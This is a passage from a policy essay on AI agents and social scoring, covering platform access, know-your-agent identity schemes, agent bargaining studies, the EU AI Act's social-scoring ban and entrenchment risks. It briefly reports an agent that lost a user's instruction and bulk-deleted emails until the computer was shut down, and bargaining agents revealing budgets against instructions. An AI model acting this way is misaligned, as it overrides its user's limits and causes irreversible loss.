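A listings site can turn away the tenant's agent before anyone looks at her scores. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that US law and websites' terms of service give platforms almost unlimited discretion to block agents or give them worse access, often in secret. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over automated access, and the preliminary injunction in that case points towards a rule that an agent needs permission from both its user and the platform. Under that rule, the site could block the tenant's agent even if she had authorised it.

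Platforms have good reasons to block some software. In an older case, eBay won an order against an auction aggregator whose crawler generated about 1.5% of its daily traffic. Agents could also book every viewing on a rental site within seconds. Pattison and colleagues would let platforms restrict agents only as far as needed to address a concrete harm. For instance, a site could limit each renter to three bookings at a time, whether the renter or an agent made them. They also want platforms to disclose how they treat agents, and agents to disclose whom they act for. Competition between sites is a weaker check, because a landlord may list a flat on only one.

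Payment networks have a similar power over anything that costs money, and they are building the means to use it on agents.

### Know your agent

Banks have to verify their customers' identities under "know your customer" rules, and "know your agent" schemes extend these checks to software. Gordon (2026), in *'Know your agent'*, quotes Zhuoqun Bian, who runs a technology company in China's Ant Group, on what a bank needs to ask: "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?"

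*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) describes how a check could work. Suppose the tenant allows her agent to book up to five viewings before the end of June. The agent presents this permission to the listings site, with a digital signature from the company that operates the agent. The site checks the signature, then whether the permission covers the booking, then whether the booking breaks the site's own limits. If the agent tries to book a sixth viewing, the site refuses and gives a reason. If a booking passes every check, the site makes it and sends the tenant a receipt, so that she can challenge the booking.

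China's version is more centralised. Under a national standard released on 26 June 2026, a registration provider verifies each agent, gives it a unique code and issues credentials that the provider can later suspend or revoke, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026). Agents must authenticate each other before they interact, so one that lost its credentials could not deal with any agent that followed the standard. The standard is only guidance for now, but SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*, a briefing for European industry, reports that Chinese authorities plan to make the identity codes mandatory after trials. Foreign agents might then need a code to operate in China.

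Ant Group, which owns Sesame Credit, launched a commercial service called APASS in September 2026. *当智能体自主行动，信任机制怎么建* (崔, 2026) describes its three layers of identity, which cover the agent, the state in which it is running, and the party responsible for it. APASS checks identity and authority before a transaction, watches for unusual behaviour or departures from what the user intended during it, and keeps evidence afterwards. The layer that identifies the responsible party would make it technically easy to add an agent's conduct to its owner's score, though this is not a reported practice.

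Visa and Mastercard also have schemes, and in September they began working with Ant International on common principles. Their press release, *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (Business Wire, 2026), lists three shared elements: tracing each agent to a verified operator, certifying its security and behaviour, and monitoring its transactions. Each network will keep making its own decisions. *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) reports that Visa and a J.P. Morgan business are among the companies running pilots.

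The case for these schemes is strongest when agents handle payments. If an agent takes a deposit for a flat that doesn't exist, the victim needs to find the person or company behind it, but an ERC-8004 registration might lead only to an anonymous wallet. Identity could also limit accidents. 崔 describes an executive who told an agent to ask before deleting any emails. The agent lost that instruction during a long task and began deleting emails in bulk, and the executive had to shut down the computer to stop it. Fu Shan, a Chinese security researcher, blames agents' lack of a separate, verifiable identity. Such an identity would have let the email service apply stricter limits to the agent than to its owner, though it would not have restored the instruction.

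The same checks can shut people out. In *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, Ayers argues that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as that of the person or organisation behind it. Ayers runs Socure, which sells identity checks, and he wants more thorough ones. But his argument implies that someone without accepted documents can't have a trusted agent.

Mistakes would do more harm if the networks shared them. Suppose three networks each monitor the same 10 million agents and wrongly suspend one in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, probably no agent loses access to all three. If each network also copies the others' suspensions, about 30,000 agents lose access to all three.

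Identifying an agent could also cost its principal money. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players labelled "human" earned about 7 pence more from two-player agreements than players labelled "AI" (95% confidence interval 2 to 11 pence). The sum is small, but an agent that has to identify itself would face the same disadvantage in every negotiation.

Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show that such checks can work, but he doesn't know whether the approach will work for housing and benefits. Many agents will also have no identification, because they work through the user's own browser and look like the user. He therefore recommends limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap or a new confirmation before any irreversible step. These limits would protect the tenant without requiring her to register an agent.

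### The companies that make the models

The landlord's agent and the tenant's agent might run on the same company's model. The company's training would affect how both agents read an application and how hard they bargain, even though the company doesn't choose the tenant. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a 2026 study of simulated supply-chain bargaining, found that more capable models created more value, but that the choice of provider strongly affected who got it, and that a provider's bargaining profile could outweigh a model's capability. If an update made a popular model judge gaps in employment more harshly, thousands of landlords could tighten their standards on the same day without deciding to.

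Landlords could give more precise instructions or switch to another model. However, few companies can afford to train the most capable models, as Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agentic Inequality*. Customers who use a model through its developer's servers may also have little control over updates. Running a downloaded model themselves would avoid this but requires computing power and expertise.

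### People with better agents

Sharp and colleagues expect people's advantages to depend on whether they have an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. A large landlord could outdo the tenant on all three.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how an agent's quality affects the deals its user gets. Nine language models bargained over electronics, vehicles and properties, using real retail prices. The seller's agent knew the estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent had a budget. Compared with deals in which a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, acted for both sides, buyers with weaker agents paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents earned 7% to 14% less.

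The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model altered the discount by up to 14.9 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was buying, while changing the buyer's model altered it by at most 2.6 points when GPT-3.5 was selling.

The loss estimates come from only the 39 cases that all seven pairs of models completed. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties probably dominate the results. The models are also much weaker than those of late 2026.

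Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a similar gap with newer models. Agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without consulting them during the negotiations. In two of the four versions of the market, each person was randomly assigned either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

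The employees didn't seem to notice the difference between the models' deals. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Goods changed hands only in a version where everyone had Opus, so people judged Haiku's deals without having to go through with them. Real losses might be easier to notice, but a tenant would rarely see what a better agent could have got her.

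It is less clear whether good instructions can make up for a weak model. Anthropic found that telling agents to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which outcomes varied more when people wrote instructions for their agents than when they bargained with each other directly. Better information doesn't guarantee a better deal either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), telling the seller's agent about the buyer's preferences helped the buyer and slightly hurt the seller.

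A stronger agent gains something closer to control over a score, beyond a better price, when it can influence which data the other side reveals. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, some buyers' agents disclosed their budgets when asked, despite instructions not to. Sellers' agents then aimed for that amount, even when it was above the list price. A landlord's agent might similarly persuade a tenant's agent to share her employer's rating. A simple rule against sharing it, enforced outside the model, could protect her better than a more skilled negotiator.

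### AI systems, or nobody

AI systems could acquire some of the five powers because their owners delegated them. A landlord who tells an agent to find "the best tenant" lets it choose the target, the data and the threshold. The agent might then use preferences nobody asked for, like those models formed in the hiring game. The landlord can take these powers back if he notices the problem and the agent obeys.

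Tomašev and colleagues describe proposals for self-governing agents that would run energy grids or fleets of robots and might have no owner. They also expect AI agents to do much of the work of overseeing other agents, though regulators could still impose sanctions and revoke credentials.

The tenant's case best fits the last possibility, that nobody controls the result. Her employer never meant to keep her out of a flat, and the landlord never meant to punish her for looking after her father. When nobody is in control, nobody can easily turn the whole system against a particular person, but she also has nobody to persuade to change the result. One remedy would be to require whoever acts on a rating to hear appeals against it. The landlord would then have to find out why her rating was low, or stop using a rating he couldn't explain.

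### Auctions with equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues propose auctions to counter the advantages of people with better agents. Every user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents would bid for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. A division of resources passes his *envy test* if no one would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

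Suppose a city used such an auction, without trust scores, to let two public flats, and gave two renters 100 credits each. A nurse pays 70 for the flat near the hospital and keeps 30. A commuter pays 20 for the flat near the station and keeps 80. The result passes the test if neither would prefer the other's flat and remaining credits to their own.

Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that equal budgets don't make the agents equal. If a weak agent has to bid 10% more than a strong one to win the same things, its user's 100 credits are worth only about 91. People without agents would need another way to take part. Equal budgets can also be unfair to people with greater needs. A renter in a wheelchair might have to outbid people who merely like ground-floor flats. The city could give her extra credits, but someone would have to decide how many.

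The city would also have to stop one person from claiming forty budgets. Tomašev and colleagues suggest requiring proof that each account belongs to a different human, for example through an iris scan or verified people who vouch for each other. This would bring back an identity check, and whoever controlled it could keep people out.

### Missions and who would choose them

Their other proposal, a "mission economy", would reward agents for progress towards a shared goal, such as reducing plastic pollution. The term comes from the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on directing markets towards public goals.

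A city that wanted fewer empty flats could pay agents 10 credits for each one they helped to fill. An agent that arranged twelve one-month lets in the same flat would earn 120 credits, while one that found a tenant for the whole year would earn 10. Paying for each occupied month would fix this, but it would also give agents a reason to favour applicants who seemed likely to stay, and so to score tenants, even though this was not part of the mission's goal.

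Tomašev and colleagues cite five criticisms of mission-oriented policy, including that it takes a contested goal for granted, relies too heavily on top-down government and picks winners in advance. They answer that missions should reward outcomes without favouring particular organisations. The example of the flats suggests that this isn't enough, because the measure of the outcome can be a bad one.

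Both proposals would give great power to whoever ran them. The issuer of the credits would decide how many credits each person got, what they could buy and who counted as a separate person. The body that chose the mission would set the target for every agent that wanted to earn credits. Tomašev and colleagues want missions to come from consensus and democratic processes, but they don't say which body should choose them or set the budgets. For a city's flats, an elected council could choose the mission and set the budgets, while a separate office registered residents and a court heard appeals. Such an arrangement would be harder for computing power or data, because the bidders could come from many countries and no electorate would include them all.

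## Which kinds of social scoring the law forbids

Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some kinds of social scoring by governments and companies since 2 February 2025. Most credit scores, insurance prices and fraud checks remain legal, as long as they use relevant data and the consequences are proportionate.

The article is a single long sentence, so a lot depends on how authorities read it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (February 2025) interpret it with examples. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes these guidelines as non-binding, and the EU Court of Justice could still read the ban differently.

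### What has to be true before the ban applies

For the ban to apply, somebody must first sell, supply or use an AI system. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. Ordinary software that adds and subtracts fixed numbers of points, as Meritown's rules require, might not meet this definition. A plain list of people who have defied a court would not meet it either.

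For the ban to apply, the system must also evaluate or classify people over a period of time, based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. A ranking or label is enough. Social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules, while personal characteristics include income, health, address and type of car, so almost any tenant or credit score would qualify. The requirement of a period of time is less clear. The European Commission thinks the ban doesn't cover a one-off rating from a single, specific context, but warns against using this as a loophole.

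The ban mostly exempts scores given to companies, so it would not usually cover risk grades like those Fujian gives its firms. It could apply if a company's score were based on ratings of its employees and directly affected those employees.

The ban applies only if the score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment for someone. An extra inspection counts, even if it does no proven harm. Rewards can count too, because moving one family up a housing list moves others down. The ban can apply even when a human makes the final decision, if the AI's output plays a sufficiently important role. It can also apply when one organisation produces the score and another uses it.

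### The two tests

Even then, the practice is illegal only if the treatment fails at least one of two tests. The first concerns *unrelated contexts*. In the tenant's case, her employer recorded her leave to manage its staff, and a landlord used the resulting rating to choose a tenant. The Commission gives a similar example of a welfare agency that uses people's performance at work to estimate whether they are cheating on household allowances.

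The landlord could answer that an unreliable employee may lose her job and stop paying rent. The Commission looks for an apparent connection between the data and the purpose of the evaluation, but doesn't say how strong that connection must be. A statistical correlation alone is probably not enough, because scorers rarely want data that have no predictive value, so such a test would exclude very little.

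The second test is whether the treatment is *unjustified or disproportionate*. A practice can fail this test even if it uses only relevant data. Suppose a tenant once paid her rent a day late, and three years later the agent of a landlord with 5,000 flats refuses to let her any of them. Her payment history is relevant, but the penalty is far too severe. In the Commission's example, which closely resembles Meritown, a city withdraws benefits from residents it considers untrustworthy, partly because they volunteer too little, return library books late or put their rubbish out on the wrong day.

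### When a score is already a decision

A score that the ban doesn't cover can still break the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that computers make without meaningful human involvement and that seriously affect someone. Companies that sell scores could once simply answer that their customers made the decisions. SafeRent's lawyers argued much the same in the American case of Mary Louis.

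The EU Court of Justice rejected that answer in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The score was the probability that the person would meet payment commitments, based on how people with similar characteristics had behaved. SCHUFA disclosed the score but not how it had weighted the data. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, reports the court's ruling that producing such a score automatically can itself be an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

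Otherwise, the bank might be unable to explain the score, and the agency that could explain it would have no duty to do so. The ruling doesn't outlaw credit scores. Article 22 allows automated decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person explicitly consents to, but people generally keep safeguards such as the right to contest the decision.

The word "strongly" leaves room for dispute. A bank that rejects 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly relies on the score, even if an employee signs each letter. The tenant's case is harder because her landlord's agent averaged three scores. She lost the flat because of her employer's rating, though it counted for only a third of the total. If a manager chose that rating by hand, the employer did not make an automated decision, although the landlord's agent may have.

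In a later case, C-203/22, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to FPF, the court held that people are entitled to meaningful information about the procedures and principles behind such a score.

### Banks and insurers

The European Commission considers a credit score based on bank data legal if it uses relevant financial information and follows consumer law. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances. The directive excludes sensitive data, such as health data, and data from social networks.

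Bank statements contain information about both a customer's finances and her personal life. A monthly payment to a clinic is an expense, but it also suggests that she is ill. A lender can subtract the payment from her income without using it to predict her health. Gambling is a less clear case. If she loses €200 a month, she has €200 less for repayments, but a model might also treat gambling as a sign of bad character and lower her score by much more than the lost money justifies.

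Data that are legal to use for one purpose can be illegal to use for another. In one of the Commission's examples of a banned practice, a life insurer obtains spending data from a bank, and an AI system uses them to recommend higher premiums even though they are unrelated to eligibility for the insurance. But a car insurer may charge more when a device in the car shows that the driver speeds, as long as the increase is proportionate to the risk.

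An insurer that reads social media is usually closer to the first example. Raising a woman's life insurance premium because her friends post pictures of parties would probably fail the first test. But if she declared that she doesn't smoke and then posted a photo of herself smoking, the photo would be directly relevant to her declaration, and the Commission allows companies to look for fraud using objectively relevant sources. An insurer that checked a specific suspicion would have a better defence than one that scanned every customer's posts, because generalised surveillance counts against a practice.

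### Drivers and their stars

The ban probably doesn't protect the driver whose rating fell to 4.48 after a traffic jam. The Commission distinguishes AI scoring from a simple average of customers' ratings, even if the platform uses that average to decide who keeps working. The ban could apply if the platform's AI combined her rating with her cancellations, messages and location to predict whether she was reliable. Most of that information would come from her work, so the main question would be whether losing her job was a proportionate response.

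The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, deals with her problem more directly. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. If she asks for a review, the platform must reply within two weeks. The directive also forbids platforms to process data about workers' emotional state or private conversations.

However, a worker can't fully rely on a directive until it becomes national law. Countries had until 2 December 2026 to do this. In a country that missed the deadline, courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a worker generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private platform.

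### A landlord's agent with a long memory

Suppose a tenant complains about mould, and the landlord's agent saves a note that she is "difficult". Two years later she applies for another of his flats, and the agent ranks her last.

The note and its effects both concern renting, so the first test probably doesn't help her. The second may, because a landlord has no obvious legitimate reason to punish a tenant for reporting mould. Her problem is the earlier condition about time. A label based on one complaint looks like a one-off rating, while a file that the agent updates with every message over two years looks more like an evaluation over time, but nobody knows how authorities will distinguish the two.

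She would also struggle to find out about the note. If an authority inspects the system, the landlord and the supplier must show that their practice is legitimate and disclose what data it uses. That duty helps her only if the authority has a reason to inspect. The GDPR gives her a right to ask for her data, but she would first have to suspect that the agent had stored information about her.

### A score with no single provider

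The ban is hardest to apply to implicit social scoring, though the guidelines cover some of it. They state that data about behaviour often come from many sources and that one organisation might act on another's score. If an employment service treats the cleaner worse because of a "high risk" label from the housing agency, the service is using that label, whoever created it. If the label arrived without its source, the service may also be unable to show that the data came from a related context, and that should count against it in an inspection.

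A score made of many small judgements is more likely to fall outside the ban. Suppose five agents each take four points off a rental applicant's score, for reasons that are defensible in their own contexts. She is refused the flat because she has lost 20 points, but none of the five has treated her disproportionately. An authority could pursue the landlord who acted on the total, though he might not know how it arose.

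In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) identify a more general weakness. The Act assumes that regulators can tell where one AI system ends, that its risks stay fairly stable and that each party has a clear role. All these assumptions are less reliable for agents that adapt and use other companies' tools. Most agents count as AI systems, but they don't necessarily fall into the "high-risk" category, which has the strictest duties for permitted systems.

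### Who enforces the ban

National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, though a separate authority may supervise banks. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's AI Office also gained powers over prohibited practices on 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the Commission's proposal to have the office supervise systems whose provider also makes the underlying model. The office would then supervise an AI letting agent that OpenAI built on its own model, while a national authority would supervise a start-up's agent built on the same model.

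Enforcement started slowly. EU countries had to name their authorities by August 2025, but Marcelin counts only eight of the 27 on the European Commission's list of national contact points in March 2026. FPF dates enforcement from August 2025, when the rules on penalties began to apply. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first review of the banned practices, dates it from August 2026.

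In early 2026, FPF knew of no announced action over social scoring, and no case seems to have become public since. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, which included telemarketing firms (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). The procedural rules for fines by the AI Office were still a draft in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the office would have five years to impose a fine, and that six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years.

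### Duties that apply now and duties that wait

Much of the AI Act's protection against bad scoring was supposed to come from its rules for high-risk systems, which include systems used for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these rules by 16 months.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on automated decisions | May 2018 |
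| Ban on social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Consumer Credit Directive's limits on data, and right to an explanation | 20 November 2026 |
| Risk management, data quality and human oversight for high-risk scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| Checks by some users of high-risk systems on the effects on fundamental rights | 2 December 2027 |

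A landlord's chatbot therefore already has to disclose that it is AI when it writes to a tenant, but this duty doesn't cover software that ranks her application without telling her.

The Commission has published a method, aimed at EU-funded AI researchers, for the later rights checks. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a four-level scale for how likely and how severe the harm to each right would be. The method uses no numerical scores and doesn't average across rights, so a lender can't offset a serious risk of discrimination with excellent privacy protection. It therefore avoids a fault in Meritown's points scheme, in which volunteering can cancel out family abuse.

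The delayed duties may not apply to tenant screening. Respondents to the Commission's 2025 consultation pointed out that the high-risk list doesn't clearly cover it. Unless the Commission's classification guidelines or a later amendment settle this, a tenant score could be either illegal under the ban or subject to few of the Act's other rules.

Borrowers' right to an explanation will come from the Consumer Credit Directive, because the AI Act's right applies only where no other EU law provides one. Górski argues that these explanations should include a legal justification as well as a technical account. A borrower might learn from a technical account that her age contributed 40% to her rejection, but not whether the lender was allowed to consider it.

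### American rules on reports and refusals

US federal law has no general ban on social scoring. It mainly regulates who may see a report on a person and what they must tell that person if they turn them down. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers reports that a company assembles to help others decide about credit, insurance, jobs or housing. These reports may describe a person's character, general reputation and way of life, information that could trigger the EU ban.

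A landlord who rejects an applicant because of such a report must tell her so and name the company that supplied it. She can get a free copy if she asks within 60 days, and the company must normally investigate a disputed entry within 30 days. If the landlord used a credit score, he must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The company must remove most negative information from the report after seven years. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, or to tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

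These rules apply to simple software and paper files as well as to AI, and they give the rejected person something to act on. But they would not stop a landlord from considering an accurate report that she often missed work. They also have a gap that matters for agents, because a company's account of its own dealings with someone is generally not a credit report. The note about mould would fall outside the Act while only the landlord's agent held it, and so might a rating that an employer sent directly to a landlord. If a company collected such notes from many landlords and sold them, the Act would apply.

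### Too narrow or too broad

*Scoring EU citizen in the AI era* points out that the AI Act doesn't regulate scoring as a whole, and that lawmakers debated the social scoring ban relatively little. The strongest complaint about the ban's narrow scope is that it depends on the technology used. A city could harm its residents just as much with a spreadsheet of fixed penalties as with a neural network, but the ban might cover only the neural network. Other laws would still apply. A Dutch court relied on the right to private life to stop SyRI years before the AI Act.

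Some exceptions are also generous. The European Commission accepts that authorities may use data on people's "behavioural compliance" in refugee camps when deciding on resettlement or employment, if the data are relevant and the procedures lawful. People in a camp can hardly avoid being watched, and authorities have a lot of freedom in how they score them if obedience can count as relevant.

The opposite worry is that the ban will discourage useful risk assessment. Many scores meet the early conditions, so their legality often depends on how authorities interpret "unrelated" and "disproportionate" in each case. A cautious company might drop a helpful source of data rather than risk a large fine.

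Public agencies may lose accuracy too. Suppose an agency can investigate 1,000 housing grants and finds 100 frauds using income and housing records. If data on the applicants' internet connections raised that to 120, obeying the ban would mean missing 20 frauds and investigating 20 more innocent people. But the agency would have to collect internet data on every applicant, including the great majority who never cheat. Avoiding that is a defensible reason for the ban, despite the lost accuracy.

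The European Commission's consultation offers limited evidence on which worry is more common. Of 547 respondents, slightly more than 10% wanted additional prohibitions of some kind, and most did not ask to remove any existing ones. But the Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, and the consultation took place in mid-2025, before any authority had shown how it would apply the ban.

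## How a scoring economy could become hard to undo

In 2026 the EU postponed part of the AI Act with one amendment, and it could widen the Act's ban on social scoring with another. Laws are this easy to change only while people can notice a problem, complain about it and find officials who will act. An arrangement becomes *entrenched* when it grows hard or impossible to change, even for a majority that wants to change it. A scoring economy could become entrenched in at least six ways, most of which could happen without anyone intending them.

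### Costly to change or permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and any realistic way of getting it back. People could be healthy and prosperous and still be disempowered in this sense. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets the definition. Robodebt was hard to stop but not permanent, since the Australian government ended it about three years after heavy public criticism began.

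Decades of failure to abolish a score don't prove that it is permanent. A country that has failed for 30 years may still succeed in the 31st. Sienicki and Sienicki want anyone who calls a loss irreversible to explain why no realistic route back remains. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) similarly distinguish between catastrophes from which humanity eventually recovers and those from which it never can. Their examples of the second kind include a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

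### Forgetting how to decide by hand

A housing agency might give its AI agents the simple claims first and the difficult ones later. Its experienced officials retire, and few young people train to replace them. Ten years later, the agency handles 120,000 claims a year and has ten officials left. If each official decides five claims a day, 220 days a year, together they can decide 11,000 a year, so one year's claims would take them almost 11 years.

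If the agents then treat some claimants badly, the minister may put up with it, because switching them off would stop nearly everyone's payments. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an organisation can keep legal authority over a system and physical access to it, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Grey and Segerie call people's growing dependence on AI for mental work "enfeeblement".

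This mechanism makes it harder to remove the agents than to stop using the scores. The agency could keep its agents and order them to ignore "high risk" labels, or buy agents from another company. It would still need a few people who understood the work well enough to check that the new instructions had the right effect.

### The score that everyone else uses

A shared score is more useful to a landlord when many other landlords report to it, because more applicants will have a record. This can keep a bad score in use after a better one appears.

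Suppose a landlord saves $1 a year for every 1,000 landlords who report to the same score. The established score has 90,000 landlords, so each saves $90. A new score has only 10,000 but makes fewer mistakes, which is worth an extra $5 to each landlord, so each of its users saves $15. If all 100,000 landlords used the new score, they would save $105 each. But a landlord who switches alone loses $75 a year, so each waits for the others. Tenants, who might gain the most from fewer mistakes, don't choose the score.

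A regulator could end the deadlock by requiring the established scorer to share its records. The new score would then save its users $105 from the first day. But old mistakes would spread along with the records, as the cleaner's "high risk" label did.

### Evidence that nobody collects

A lender that turns away everyone with a score below 600 never finds out which of them would have repaid. If it turns away 10,000 people and 8,500 of them would have repaid, none of those repayments appear in its data. A reformer who wants a lower cutoff has no evidence to offer, while the lender can show that most of the people it accepted repay. Being refused a loan can also make someone a worse risk, for example if she can't repair her car and loses her job. A high interest rate can have the same effect.

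The lender could estimate how many of these people would repay by lending to 100 of them at random. If 85 repaid, the share of the whole group who would repay is probably between 77% and 91%. With loans of $200, the 15 defaults would cost the lender at most $3,000. A rival lender has a stronger reason to try this, because it could win 8,500 good customers. Ignoring other costs, the rival would make money if it earned more than about 18% on each good loan.

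Gaming can also end the use of a score, because a lender has little reason to keep using one that no longer predicts who will repay. But this works only if the scorer wants accurate predictions. A government that scores people to make them obey may be satisfied with citizens who only pretend to agree with it.

### A protest that nobody starts

Suppose criticising the scores lowers a person's score. Some critics go quiet, others then see fewer people on their side, and some of them go quiet too. Eventually, even the critics may think hardly anyone agrees with them.

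In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that small differences between people can have a large effect on what a group does. A person's *threshold* is the number of others who must act before she will, the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for her. Granovetter's example is a riot, but the model also applies to strikes and peaceful protests.

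A group of 100 people could have protest thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be protesting before a person joins. The person with threshold 0 starts alone, which brings in the person with threshold 1, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If a penalty raises every threshold by one, the lowest threshold is 1 and nobody starts, even though no one has changed their opinion of the scores.

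Granovetter made an even smaller change to the original crowd, replacing the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The first person acts, nobody follows, and a newspaper would probably report a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. A crowd's average willingness to act is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. *Threshold Models Revised* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) contrasts Granovetter's 100 people with a group that is much keener to act but has nobody willing to act first.

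The result doesn't depend on a perfect ladder of thresholds, which is unlikely in real life. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, and that anyone with a threshold below zero will protest even if no one else does. Nearly all 100 people end up protesting. If a penalty raises every threshold by two, the protest stops growing at about four people.

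In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Timur Kuran (1989) explains how people arrive at such thresholds. Someone who hides her opinion of a government protects her reputation but suffers for betraying her beliefs. She largely ignores how her choice affects the government, because one person's public opinion hardly changes who rules.

Suppose a tenant who dislikes the scores loses 6 points of self-respect by pretending to like them. When nobody criticises the scores, pretending also earns her 10 points through better treatment by employers and landlords. That reward falls by 2 points for every 10% of the population that criticises them openly. She will speak up once more than 20% of people do, because the reward is then less than the 6 points she loses by pretending. If the scoring system adds a 4-point penalty for critics, she will wait until more than 40% have spoken.

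Because people hide their views, a government that most of them hate can look unshakeable and then fall within months. In September 1977 a CIA study found the Shah of Iran's position very secure, and the monarchy ended 16 months later. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition, privately told close associates that the Shah would survive. A scoring system's apparent popularity is therefore weak evidence that people want it or that it will last. But Kuran chose to study revolutions that surprised people, so these cases can't show how often hidden opposition stays hidden for good.

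Better surveillance could make it harder for people to discover that others agree with them. According to the model in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025), people who face strict but proportionate punishment often limit themselves to mild dissent, because the authorities often miss small offences and punish them lightly. Under perfect surveillance, the model predicts that bold people say what they want and everyone else censors themselves completely. An AI system that noticed every sarcastic remark about the scores might therefore remove the mild complaints through which people discover this agreement. The model also predicts more self-censorship in Russia than in China, other things being equal, because Russia's newest internet controls allow deeper surveillance.

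A secret ballot avoids most of this. Kuran defines a person's private preference as the position she would take in a secret ballot, so voters could abolish a score that none of them dared to criticise, as long as some candidate dared to propose abolishing it. Conditional pledges might help too. In the bell-curve crowd, nearly everyone would protest despite the penalty if they expected nearly everyone else to. Each person's agent could promise that she would join if, say, 80 others did, and a trusted service could announce the protest once it had enough promises, provided the scorer couldn't read them.

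### Scoring the people who could change the rules

The people with the power to abolish a score may be scored themselves. In Meritown, public servants had to earn points to stay eligible for promotion. If they lost points for opposing such a scheme, its opponents would be promoted more slowly, and after some years most senior officials would be people who had never objected.

A few frightened officials can be enough to keep a score in place. Suppose six members of a nine-member committee privately want to abolish it, but two of them are applying for mortgages and vote to keep it. The motion fails by five votes to four. Kuran's model gives people different weights for this reason, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote village.

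Secure jobs make dissent less risky. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to wait for more colleagues to join a strike than tenured teachers would before joining it themselves. A judge who is hard to dismiss has similar protection, though that protection is weaker if a ruling against the scorer could stop her from renting a home. Divisions within the government also help, because a ministry that competes with the scoring ministry for money has a reason to publicise the scoring ministry's mistakes.

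There is also an argument for scoring officials like everyone else. If they were exempt, the people who make the rules would never experience them, and a minister who has lost a flat because of a stupid rating may be the best ally reformers could have. A narrower protection than full exemption would forbid scorers to consider anything officials do as part of their jobs.

### Orders that nobody has to carry out

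Most penalties still need people to apply them. Evicting 1,000 families might take 100 bailiffs, and would be difficult if 40 of them refused. With electronic locks, a landlord's agent could shut out all 1,000 families at once, much as the lifts stop responding to Julius in Doctorow's novel. The landlord would then no longer need the bailiffs who might have refused.

Kulveit and colleagues think this would be part of AI's appeal to governments. AI systems under a government's control would also not build up power of their own, unlike human officials. A state with good enough systems might predict unrest and shut it down before it put pressure on the government.

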